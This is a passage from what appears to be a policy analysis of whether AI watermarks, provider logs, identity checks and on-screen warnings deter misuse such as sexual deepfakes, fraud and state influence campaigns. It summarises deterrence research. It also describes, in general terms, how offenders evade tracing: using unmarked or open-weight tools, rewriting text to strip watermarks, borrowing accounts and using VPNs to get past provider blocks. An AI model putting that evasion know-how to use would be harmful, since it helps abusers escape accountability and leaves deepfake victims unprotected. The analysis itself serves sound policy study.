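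A report was more likely in this case because the picture disrupted a public facility, a government agency had its own reason to check it, and the suspect was within reach of local police. Most fakes have none of these features. A sexual deepfake in a private group chat, for example, may never reach anyone who wants to report it.

In October 2026 William Hamish Yeates became the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake laws, for making and distributing explicit AI images of a teenage girl. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports a sentence of two years and three months, which the court suspended by releasing him on a three-year recognisance order, a formal promise of good behaviour. The judge found "no malicious motive". It is unclear how investigators identified Yeates. As with the crocodile picture, a service-level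 watermark would not have been enough to identify him. The outcome is also relevant to the severity of punishment, since the headline tells readers that courts convict people for this but that a first offender may avoid jail.

By contrast, the FBI already suspected Simon Tuck when it sought his Grok conversations. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an affidavit in which agents accuse Tuck of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. They got a warrant for the conversations in January, and X supplied the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who resembled the woman he knew. Together with the stalled British investigations, the case suggests that a formal US warrant naming a suspect may get an answer where a foreign police request about an anonymous account does not, though one success and a handful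 of failures can't prove that.

There is no evidence that a watermark led anyone to the culprit in any of these cases. This is partly because the European and Californian mandates took effect only in August 2026. But the methods that worked were a provider's own detection and ordinary police work on a known suspect, and both would have worked without watermarks.

### Identity checks

Governments could make accounts easier to trace to people by requiring AI services to verify their customers' identities, as China does. If identity verification raised the probability of finding the person from 0.5 to 0.9, the illustrative chance of punishment would rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. If people also reported and checked three times as many fakes, that chance would reach 2.7%.

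Supporters of identity checks have a stronger case than that small increase suggests. A user who has photographed their passport for a company knows that the company can name them, whatever they believe about watermarks. Checks would also make closing an account a more serious punishment. Many of the people behind xAI's 52,222 suspended accounts can presumably open new ones now, but a service that knew their identity could keep them out. For the women in the stalled British cases, the anonymity of the person who digitally undressed them in public is part of the injury, so it is hard to tell them that the account holder's privacy should come first.

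The burden of identity checks falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 each make one harmful output a year, checks would raise the number punished from about 500 to about 900 at the assumed rates. Roughly 250,000 people would have to identify themselves for each additional punishment. Deterrence could improve this ratio a good deal, but only if the checks discourage many more people than they catch.

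Identity checks would also harm some legitimate users. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, their sexuality and violent partners, and some would not ask under their own name. A journalist or dissident may need to hide research from a hostile government. Identity documents are valuable to thieves, so every service that collects them becomes a target, and a breach could link names to very private conversations. Adults without suitable documents could lose access. California's legislature seems to have given weight to concerns like these when it limited the personal information providers may demand.

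Opponents can also argue that checks would not fix the failures that matter most. According to the complaint in the Wyoming case, xAI did not hand over an IP address it already had. In Britain, victims say X did not answer. Police can't use a passport scan if the company holding it doesn't reply, and knowing the name of a suspect who is abroad doesn't return them to the country. Organised fraudsters already use stolen identities and would pass many checks with them.

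Checks could also drive misusers to unmarked tools. If that cut the share using covered tools from 60% to about 33%, the whole gain would disappear.

A narrower identification rule looks easier to defend than a general one. A service could require identification only before a user edits photographs of real people or clones a voice. An independent company could hold the documents and release a name only on a court order, which would also give some protection to people whose accounts were stolen or wrongly matched. Even then, it would make sense to improve disclosure first. Deadlines for answering police requests, complete connection records and quicker cooperation between countries would all help to identify users whom police cannot now trace, without requiring lawful users to prove their identity.

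## What people who misuse AI believe about being traced

An invisible mark can deter only people who know about it, believe it leads to them, and remember this while deciding what to do. Suppose 30% of would-be misusers know that AI outputs can be traced, half of that group think the trail would reach their own account, and half of those who think so have it in mind when they open the app. The risk would then play a part in 7.5% of decisions, and if it stopped a third of those, tracing would prevent 2.5% of the misuse. These percentages are invented, but they show how a scheme could work well in laboratory tests and hardly change anyone's behaviour.

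### Public awareness of marks and logs

Ofcom published new survey results with *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), its discussion paper on watermarks, metadata and labels. The survey found that 85% of adults wanted online platforms to attach visible labels to AI content, but only 34% had ever seen such a label. This suggests that in mid-2025 most people had not noticed even the visible part of the system. The 34% is not an estimate of how many people know about hidden watermarks, since people can read about those without ever noticing a label.

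Awareness has probably grown since then. Anthropic's announcement that it would watermark Claude's text drew an immediate reaction, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) calls the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. The most prominent complaint was that a watermark would inevitably make generated code worse, which contradicts the measured results for this kind of watermark. Many people therefore heard about the watermark through an argument over product quality, and would not have learned much from it about who can be traced.

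More accurate knowledge about tracing could weaken deterrence. A teenager with a vague idea that "AI pictures can be traced" may hold back. As long as watermarks identify only the service and not the user, part of their deterrent effect depends on misunderstandings like this one.

Provider logs are different, because someone who learned what they contain would have good reason to worry more. Ofcom's question about labels doesn't measure awareness of logs. Some users have behaved as if logs did not exist, including the dark-web administrator who described his ChatGPT prompts to a stranger. But such behaviour doesn't necessarily show that users are unaware they can be traced. The X users who publicly asked Grok to undress women may have understood that others could identify their accounts, and expected no consequences.

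### Why people make sexual deepfakes

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US about sexual deepfakes of other adults. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share one without consent. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Each country supplied about 2,400 respondents, so a plain average would be 4.1%. Weighting the countries by population gives the overall figure of 3.2%.

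People who created the images most often wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who shared them most often did it for fun or as a joke. A substantial minority had worse intentions. Among creators, 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% did it for money. Among sharers, the figures were 26% and 20%. All of this is self-reported. Some offenders will have denied everything, and it is easier to admit to a joke than to revenge.

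Teenagers may be far more involved than adults. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 55.3% had made at least one image with nudification software. This figure isn't directly comparable with the adult one because it includes consensual images. Still, 36.3% reported that somebody had made such an image of them without their consent. If those answers are roughly accurate, many of the people a threat of tracing needs to deter are still at school.

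Interviews give a better idea of what offenders were thinking. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. All 10 perpetrators had created and shared images. Several described what they had done as funny, and one had printed the pictures on T-shirts. Another belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared images of a member's ex-girlfriend. A couple of members raised concerns, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself on OnlyFans, a subscription site.

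None of the ten had received a legal sanction, and only one said that a victim had threatened to go to the police. Three of the victims had tried to report, but the police took no action. They advised one woman to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo. Flynn and colleagues argue that because the perpetrators faced no consequences, they saw their behaviour as less harmful. They would also have learned that the risk was low, as Lochner's young offenders did.

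One perpetrator, whom the researchers call Eugene, did think about tracing. He impersonated his ex-partner on three dating apps and filled the profiles with fake sexual images. He took the source photographs from the ex-partner's Facebook page and avoided any "that could be traced to me". He worried that someone would recognise a picture only he had, and this made him more careful but did not stop him.

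These interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the sample was small and a recruitment company drew it from people who had already agreed to take part in research. The Australian government was debating a new federal offence at the time, which may have put some people off talking. The more basic problem for judging deterrence is that the perpetrator group excluded anyone who had considered making a deepfake but decided it was too risky. The ten perpetrators also spoke more than two years before an Australian court sentenced Yeates under the federal deepfake laws, so someone in their position today might judge the risk differently.

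### What the motives imply for a threat of detection

Someone who is merely curious gains little from making the image, so $b$ is small in the inequality $b > p \cdot s$, and even a slight risk should be enough to stop them. But they may not be thinking about risk at all. One of Flynn's interviewees recalled getting an idea and just wanting to see what it looked like. For people like this, a reminder at the right moment could matter more than a higher chance of punishment.

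Someone who makes an image as a joke expects almost no penalty ($s$), because he thinks his friends will laugh and can't imagine the police or his employer taking an interest. Raising the chance of getting caught ($p$) from 1% to 50% therefore makes little difference to him. He would first have to learn that the image is a crime or could get him fired. The finding about jokes is most damaging to the case for watermarks here, because better tracing does not correct his belief that the image is harmless in the eyes of the law and his employer.

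People who want to show off an image have to tell their audience who made it. One of Flynn's interviewees enjoyed having friends ask how he had done it. Those friends already knew he had made the image, so a watermark would add nothing unless the image spread beyond them. The more realistic danger was that one of them would report him. But someone who cares this much about his reputation has a lot to lose if the image reaches his family or employer, so informal sanctions could work well on him if he thought they were likely.

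Revenge looks harder to deter. A man the researchers call Jesse circulated sexual deepfakes of a former partner, who was also his employee, in workplace WhatsApp groups and in one that included her adult daughter. He knew he might cause harm and described himself as "out of control" with anger. His case is close to the expressive kind of crime that Tyler thinks deterrence works badly against.

*Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that some perpetrators felt guilty, though the community's responses sometimes minimised the harm. A warning could appeal to that guilt as well as to fear.

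### Randomised trials of online warnings

Three Australian experiments tested whether an on-screen warning stops people as they decide whether to go ahead. The researchers built a functioning fitness website for men and put fake pornography advertisements on it. When a visitor clicked on an advertisement, software randomly determined whether he saw a full-screen warning before the fake site's entrance page or went straight there. The researchers then recorded who clicked "enter". The visitors did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to behave better than usual.

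In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. One of their four warnings read "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users", according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) studied behaviour closer to deepfake abuse. Their fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and the warning told visitors that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) compared a threatening warning with offers of help.

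| Trial | Warning | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may trace IP addresses | 81 | about 51% |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| 2024 | None | 100 | about 75% |
| 2024 | One threatening warning, two offering help | 374 | 35% to 47% |

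The tracing warning cut attempts to enter by about 22 percentage points, or three in ten. The groups were small, so the margin of error is around 14 points either way, and the true effect could be modest or very large. This is still the most direct evidence that telling people they can be traced changes what they do online.

The trials are weaker evidence that tracing was the reason people turned back. The warning about illegality did not mention tracing and worked at least as well as the warning about tracing. In the 2024 trial, offers of help also reduced entry substantially. Every warning added a page and a click, and none of the trials included a blank page with the same extra click. In the 2021 trial, 38% of people who saw the least effective of the four warnings turned back, compared with 27% of those who saw no warning, so interruption alone might account for a good part of the effect.

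The researchers also measured only clicks. Nobody uploaded a picture, and some visitors to the 2022 site may have wanted free pornography and had no image to share. The researchers could not tell whether the men who turned back went to another site afterwards.

A larger experiment took place on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses. Searches for child sexual abuse material on Ahmia return a warning and a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) rotated nine versions of the warning over 70 days. Some versions mentioned the risk of arrest, but the researchers left out tracing because Tor users know it is unlikely. After the redesign, the share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.7% to 15.7%, and a message about harm to children did best. The share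 of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably fall.

The experiment compared different wordings and layouts, since users had also seen a warning before the campaign. It didn't compare a warning with no warning, so it doesn't show that warnings fail to deter people on Tor. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a companion survey of more than 6,000 people who were looking for this material. Of those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it, though reflecting takes little effort and is easy to claim.

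Results from mainstream sites look better. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe an evaluation on Pornhub in the UK, where a warning and a chatbot intercepted 2.8 million users who had searched for abuse material, and 82% did not search for it again in the same session. The evaluation had no comparison group, however, so we can't know how many would have stopped anyway.

Interviews with convicted or arrested offenders suggest the opposite. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never come across a deterrence message, and those who had did not find it effective. One remembered a message about illegal images and said, "I carried on." This sample has the same bias as Flynn's, because men deterred by a warning would be much less likely to be in it.

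### A notice at the moment of generation

An AI service could show a similar warning when someone uploads a photograph of a real person or tries to clone a voice. The warning would appear at the same point in the user's decision as the Australian ones did. It would also meet all three conditions at the start of this section, because the user would know about the tracing, see that it applied to their own account, and have it in mind.

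The notice would have to be true. Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents had a lower opinion than adults of a warning that "police may be called", possibly because they were less inclined to believe it. A service that claimed its watermark contained the user's name would be lying, and somebody would soon say so online. But even without a watermark, a service that keeps logs could truthfully tell users that it records the request with their account details and may have to give both to the police. The notice could also tell people who make the image as a joke that making it is a crime, where it is one. The trials suggest this may be the more important part of the message.

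There are reasons to expect a smaller effect than three in ten. The men in the trials saw the warning once, but someone who edits photographs every day would soon click past it without reading it. A user who ignored the warning several times and heard nothing from the police would learn that the threat was empty. Mainstream services can also refuse an explicit request to undress someone, which prevents more than a warning would. The warning would be most useful where the service can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one, such as a request to clone a voice, which might be for a birthday message or for fraud.

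People who run nudification sites have no reason to show a notice that scares off customers. India's rules require warnings about criminal penalties and identity disclosure, but a warning in the terms of service is much less noticeable than one that fills the screen.

### Students and AI detection

University students are a useful comparison because most of them already expect detection. Josh Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, for the Higher Education Policy Institute in the UK, covered 1,041 undergraduates. About three-quarters thought their institution would spot AI use in assessed work, and the risk of being accused of misconduct was among the main things that put students off using AI. Yet 88% had used it for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier.

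In the survey, 88% of students had used AI, mostly for things like explaining concepts and summarising articles, which many universities allow. Only 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. This gap is consistent with restrictive deterrence, in which students use AI freely where it leaves no trace in the essay but avoid the use that a detector could find. The same gap could appear if most students thought that copying was wrong or that the AI's prose was bad, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

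A student hands in an essay under their own name, so the university only needs to find out whether AI wrote it. With a deepfake, it may be obvious that AI was used but unclear who made it. A watermark that shows only that AI made something therefore threatens the student but poses almost no threat to an anonymous deepfake maker. If current text watermarks deter anyone, students seem the most likely group.

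Honest students also have reason to fear detection. If 18% of 10,000 essays contain AI text, a detector with the 1% false alarm rate that OpenAI used in its tests would wrongly flag about 82 of the other 8,200. Some students may avoid permitted help with grammar because they fear being wrongly flagged.

### Lawful users who hold back

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is the best-known study of people who avoid lawful activity because somebody may be watching. Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell from about 3.0 million a month to 2.2 million within two months, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so if fear of surveillance caused the drop, it deterred people who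 had done nothing wrong.

The surveillance had gone on for years without any such effect. If readers changed their behaviour, they did so when newspapers reported on it. This supports the point that it is awareness that deters people. It is also a reason for caution, because publicity about AI tracing would reach lawful users too.

Some of the fall in views may be a return to normal, because interest in terrorism follows the news and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have pushed views up just before the disclosures. Monthly views had been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the study period. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's work on Google searches makes the chilling explanation more plausible. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and found that searches for the riskier terms fell after June 2013. Neither study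 followed individuals, so they can't show who stopped reading or why.

A notice about tracing could also put off lawful users. Suppose a million people a month upload a photograph of somebody for editing, and 1,000 of them intend to make a sexual deepfake. A notice that stopped 30% of those would prevent 300 fakes. If it also put off 1% of everyone else, it would prevent 9,990 lawful edits, or about 33 for each fake prevented. Most people would probably accept that if the lost edits were birthday cards. They might not if the notice appeared above a question about abortion or a violent husband, where the person who gives up may go without help. The case for a notice is therefore much stronger for tools that alter real people's faces and voices than for chatbots in general.

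## How offenders adapt to traceability

Someone who expects a fake to be traced to them can drop the idea, make the fake more cautiously, or look for a tool whose outputs can't be traced. Dropping the idea prevents the harm, and caution may reduce it. Moving to another tool can leave the victim no better off and the police with less evidence.

### Stopping, taking care or moving

The inequality $b > p \cdot s$ treats the choice as offending or not offending. A second tool adds another option:

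$$\text{stay} = b - p\,s \qquad \text{move} = b - m - p'\,s \qquad \text{stop} = 0$$

Here $m$ is the money and effort the move takes plus the quality lost, and $p'$ is the perceived chance of a sanction afterwards. In this model, the person picks whichever option is worth most.

Suppose a fake is worth $100 to its maker, and the expected sanction is $150 with a marked tool and $20 with an unmarked one. Using the marked tool would lose the maker $50. If switching to the unmarked tool costs $30, the maker still gains $50 and so switches. If switching costs $90, the maker would lose $10 and so doesn't make the fake. The expected sanctions are the same in both cases, so the cost of switching determines whether the maker is deterred.

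Displacement is easy to mistake for deterrence. If tracing drives 20 of every 100 misusers away from marked tools and 12 of them carry on elsewhere, only eight have stopped, but a count of marked fakes would fall by about 20%.

Criminologists call the cautious response restrictive deterrence and have studied it mostly among drug offenders. In *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, Guan and Lo (2021) reviewed 34 studies and grouped offenders' tactics by purpose. Some tactics lower the chance of arrest, such as selling only to regular customers or only at certain hours. Others limit the punishment after an arrest, such as selling marijuana because crack carries heavier penalties, or leaving the riskiest work to junior members.

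People who misuse AI could adapt in similar ways. A student might share a fake with three friends instead of the school's group chat, or make a suggestive picture instead of the explicit one he had planned. Either choice would spare the victim some harm. But caution can also protect only the offender, as it did when Eugene, one of Flynn's interviewees, chose his source pictures carefully but still posted the fakes.

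In Guan and Lo's synthesis, offenders with jobs and marriages had more to lose and offended less often. Those who had escaped arrest before tended to become overconfident, and having accomplices made offenders less afraid. Novices relied heavily on gossip and advice from more experienced offenders. An impulsive AI user acting alone has nobody to teach him caution, so he seems more likely to stop or carry on as before than to adapt skilfully. Restrictive deterrence by definition concerns people who have offended, so these studies can't show how many others the risk of arrest kept from offending at all.

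Research on street crime suggests that displacement is often partial, because offenders need things that other places lack. Some dealers in the synthesis left areas where patrols had increased, but others stayed on busy streets with cameras and extra police because their buyers were there. Braga's review of hot-spot policing likewise found no evidence that crime simply moved to nearby streets. People who misuse online tools have less reason to stay with one, since they can send a fake to the same group chat whichever website they use to make it. Street research may well underestimate how many AI misusers would switch tools.

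### Unmarked tools

In early 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied, most image generators left no mark. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two images with each of 50 popular systems, checked for watermarks and metadata, and read the documentation. They found some kind of mark in 19 systems (38%).

| How the system reached users | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
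|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own service | 10 | 8 |
| An app connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| A model or demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| An app that did not disclose whose model it used | 15 | 3 |

Even the 38% figure overstates how much anyone could have traced. Eight systems used watermarks, but five of those marked only some of their images. The other 11 relied on metadata, which a screenshot removes.

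The share of systems that mark their images is probably higher now that the EU duty applies. The audit counted ChatGPT and an obscure phone app equally, so the share doesn't estimate how many harmful fakes carry a mark. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found most of the systems by searching Google and the App Store for "AI image generation". Someone who typed the same words could have ended up with a tool that doesn't mark its images without thinking about tracing at all.

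Open-weight models are the hardest to cover with watermarking. Six of the eight systems with watermarks used an open-source method from popular open-weight models, but many other systems built on those models had no detectable watermark. Whoever runs the model decides whether the watermark stays on. EU law requires the provider of the finished system to mark its outputs, but this will be difficult to enforce against thousands of small apps, many based outside the EU.

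Offenders lose little quality by choosing an open-weight model. The best ones are now only months behind the best closed models, and an ordinary sexual deepfake doesn't require the best. Running a model at home takes suitable hardware, some skill and some patience, but a nudification site runs it for its customers, who only have to supply a photograph.

### The MrDeepFakes marketplace

Before these sites became common, people who couldn't make a convincing sexual deepfake could pay someone else to do it. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied the largest public site for this trade in late 2023. The site held about 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

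Sellers advertised custom videos at an average of $87.50, and prices in the forum ranged from $1 to $1,500. A moderator warned buyers that fakes costing $10 to $50 couldn't be any good. These figures come from only 58 posts, because buyers and sellers usually negotiated in private. The prices still give a rough value for $m$ in 2023, when a buyer could get a fake for under $100 without learning any software or opening an account with an AI company. That price is more likely to put off someone who wants a fake as a joke than someone with an obsession.

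Making the videos was much harder than buying them. Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, and half the threads in the sections on making videos were requests for help with software problems. About 81% of questions got a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours, and people who had joined in the previous 45 days started 39% of the question threads. Guan and Lo describe the same kind of shared learning among drug dealers, but this forum was open to anyone with an internet connection.

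The site's community began on Reddit and moved to its own site after Reddit banned the community in 2018. Engagement stayed fairly low for the first few years and grew rapidly from 2021. The ban may have delayed the trade's growth, although interest in deepfakes was also lower in those years.

A second ban came in May 2022, when Google prohibited training deepfakes on Colab, its cloud computing service, which many members had used for free. Some got around the ban almost at once, while others discussed buying hardware or paying another provider. Han and colleagues conclude from these discussions that such bans make the abuse harder and more expensive, perhaps enough to turn away people with less money or skill, but don't end it. Their evidence is anecdotal, and people who gave up had little reason to post about it.

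The law may have worried even committed members. When asked about a possible US federal ban, a staff member replied that it would let them "finally do something else" with their life. This is only one remark, and it is easy to say such a thing before any ban exists.

MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Its sellers kept their skills, and the community had already survived being forced out once. By then, buyers at the lower end of the market needed those sellers less. Han and colleagues had found tools in 2023 that were advertised as working from a single photograph, and a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate no longer needs a seller or thousands of pictures.

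### Removing the mark

How hard it is to remove a mark depends on the medium. Image watermarks survive most ordinary handling, so removing one usually takes deliberate effort. The attempt may damage the picture, and it can fail without the person noticing. Signed metadata, by contrast, is often lost by accident.

Text watermarks are weaker. *Watermarks Without Verification* tested the published version of Google's method on two open-weight models. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of watermarked 200-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words) and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. Many short messages would therefore escape detection without any effort by the writer. Detection on computer code was close to chance. Light editing usually leaves the mark readable, but Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a complete rewrite removes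 it. Such a rewrite takes the misuser time or reduces their control over the wording.

Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove the watermark had more than ten thousand endorsements on the software site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. If it doesn't work, its users still leave marks while believing they are safe. That would help anyone trying to detect AI text, but it lowers $p$ and so weakens deterrence.

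### How users react to text watermarks

Ordinary customers may also leave a service that watermarks its output, which gives companies a reason not to do so. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI had had a text watermark and detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if its text carried a watermark. *ChatGPT Watermarking Explained* puts the figure at about 30% of those surveyed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), OpenAI's other stated reasons were that people could tamper with the watermark and that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers.

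Survey answers are a poor guide to whether people will really leave, and most of that 30% were presumably not planning a crime. An employee may just not want the boss to know that AI drafted a report. But if a company could lose even a fraction of those customers by being the only one to mark its outputs, it has good reason to wait for its rivals. A mandate that binds all of them removes much of that problem.

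OpenAI first watermarked images, then added audio in July 2026. In October it began watermarking text in the EU because the law required it. Southern reports that developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in to the text watermark. A fraudster outside the EU may therefore get unmarked text from OpenAI without doing anything to avoid the mark. OpenAI is also giving researchers access to the text detector first, so for now a school or a victim may be unable to check a passage.

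After Anthropic's announcement, the business press reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. One common complaint was that the watermark secretly identifies users. Anthropic denies this, but *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that no outside test can settle it, because a company could give each customer a different key without changing how the text looks. Some of these customers may have left to avoid a form of tracing that doesn't exist.

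### Borrowed accounts and foreign countries

Someone who misuses AI through another person's account keeps the same tool and the same output quality. Borrowing a brother's phone takes no skill, but it leaves the police with a short list of suspects. Stealing an account or opening one with false documents takes more skill or money, and is usually another crime. It also doesn't always work. Terry Harwood allegedly used fake accounts on Grok and was still arrested.

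Fraud crews can shift the risk to subordinates, as the drug dealers did. If a recruit opens the account, tracing leads to the recruit, whom the organisers can replace. Using a stolen account also makes false attribution more likely, because tracing leads to the account's owner, who has done nothing wrong.

Living in a country that won't cooperate with investigators puts people beyond the reach of the police. Software that disguises a user's location is cheap and easy to use, but the local police can still reach the user. Almost nobody would emigrate to make a fake, so living abroad mostly protects people who were already there, including some suspects in the stalled British Grok cases.

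The table gives rough judgements of what each adaptation costs with today's tools.

| Adaptation | Skill and money | Loss of quality | Who can bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked or open-weight tool | Very little on a website, more on one's own computer | Small for most images | All four groups |
| Weakening or removing the mark | Little for short text, more for images | Changed wording or a damaged picture | Committed makers, fraudsters, state-backed operators |
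| Someone else's account | Little to borrow one, more to steal or fake one | None | Fraudsters and state-backed operators, and sometimes the others |
| Another jurisdiction | Little to disguise a location, a great deal to move | None | State-backed operators, and fraudsters already abroad |

### State-backed operators after exposure

State-backed operators can use all four adaptations, yet some leave plenty of evidence in provider logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The other, an Iranian campaign, used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a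 six-point scale, its first high-impact ratings (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026).

The Russian operators got around OpenAI's block on their country with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They then used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those conversations revealed information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

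A watermark would have revealed much less. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians produced much of the research centre's published material. Paying people to write is an old way to produce text without an AI watermark, and a government can afford it.

OpenAI has published reports like this for two and a half years, and new operations keep appearing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a pro-Russian group that OpenAI banned in August 2026, and CyberScoop describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. All three used VPNs. Public exposure has not ended the practice, but the new operations may come from different groups than those exposed earlier, and nobody can count the operations that governments quietly dropped.

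The October report also does not show what the banned operators did next. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) comes closest to offering evidence of persistence. It discusses a possible connection to the influence network once run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, whom US prosecutors charged in 2018 and who died in 2023. The connection is unproven, but if it is real, the network has survived both public exposure and the loss of its founder.

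Exposure can still disrupt these campaigns. Editors can stop publishing an invented journalist, and local staff can resign once they learn who employs them. But exposure does less to deter the people who run the campaigns, because someone employed by the Russian state has little to fear personally from losing a ChatGPT account.

### Is most misuse casual?

Critics argue that marking AI outputs is useless because anyone who wants to avoid it can. Supporters reply that most misusers are casual and won't bother to avoid it. Some evidence supports each view.

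The critics are largely right about state-backed operators, organised fraudsters and the most committed makers of sexual deepfakes, for whom $m$ is small compared with what they gain. But the critics go too far in extending this to everyone. Some MrDeepFakes members complained that they couldn't afford a graphics card or the electricity to run it. Someone who makes a fake out of curiosity has much less reason than those members to put up with extra expense or trouble.

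Supporters of attribution can point out that many people who admit to making sexual deepfakes say they were experimenting or joking, and that few of the X users who made public requests to Grok seem to have been hiding. But casual misusers don't necessarily use tools that mark their outputs. Nudification sites are popular, and visiting one takes no more planning than opening Grok. As mainstream services refuse more requests to undress people, casual misusers may move to sites that don't mark outputs, whether or not they worry about being traced.

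Most misusers may also be casual ones who together make only a minority of the fakes. On MrDeepFakes, 657 users uploaded over 95% of the videos, an average of about 62 each. Suppose 90 of every 100 misusers are casual and make two fakes each, while the other ten make 60 each. The casual misusers would then make 23% of the fakes, and stopping half of these misusers would prevent about 12% of all fakes.

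That percentage could understate the benefit to victims. Most of the people in the MrDeepFakes videos were celebrities, often with several videos each, while a casual maker's two fakes may show two different classmates. Preventing those two fakes could spare more people than preventing two videos of one actress.

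## What earlier traceability schemes achieved

Governments and schools have made other acts easier to trace for decades. Police keep DNA profiles of offenders, Sweden let copyright owners find out who was behind an internet address, and many countries require identity documents to buy a SIM card. The United States requires phone companies to digitally sign the calls they carry, South Korea verified the identities of people who commented online, and universities run essays through plagiarism software. None of these schemes closely resembles an AI watermark, but researchers could observe how people behaved after they were introduced, which nobody has yet done for AI marking.

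### DNA databases

When police find DNA at a crime scene, they can compare it with a database of profiles from people they have dealt with before. A match identifies someone who might otherwise never have been a suspect. The database doesn't help with a first offence by someone who isn't in it.

Denmark provides the best evidence. Until May 2005, police could store a DNA profile only for the most serious crimes, and only if the DNA was essential to the case. A reform that month extended registration to anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men who ended up in the database rose from 4% to almost 40% by October.

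Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used that jump as a natural experiment. They compared men aged 18 to 30 whom police charged in the two years before the reform with men charged in the two years after it. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were still starting to implement the reform. The sample covers 38,674 men and 66,911 charges. Since the two groups had nearly the same predicted risk of reoffending, a sudden difference in later convictions probably comes from the database.

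| Time since the charge | Convicted again, before the reform | Effect of registration | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.3% | −6.5 points | −42% |
| 2 years | 29.8% | −7.5 points | −25% |
| 3 years | 37.5% | −4.7 points | −13% |

These figures are cumulative, so the smaller gap after three years means that some of the men who had no new conviction at first were convicted later. The three-year estimate is also only marginally significant. But part of the narrowing is an artefact, because unregistered men who reoffended after the reform were likely to be added to the database then, which made the two groups more alike over time.

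Registration cut the one-year reconviction rate by 71% for first-time offenders and by 30% for men with earlier charges. Property and violent crime both fell. The estimates for sexual offences were close to zero, but these offences made up less than 1% of repeat crime, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

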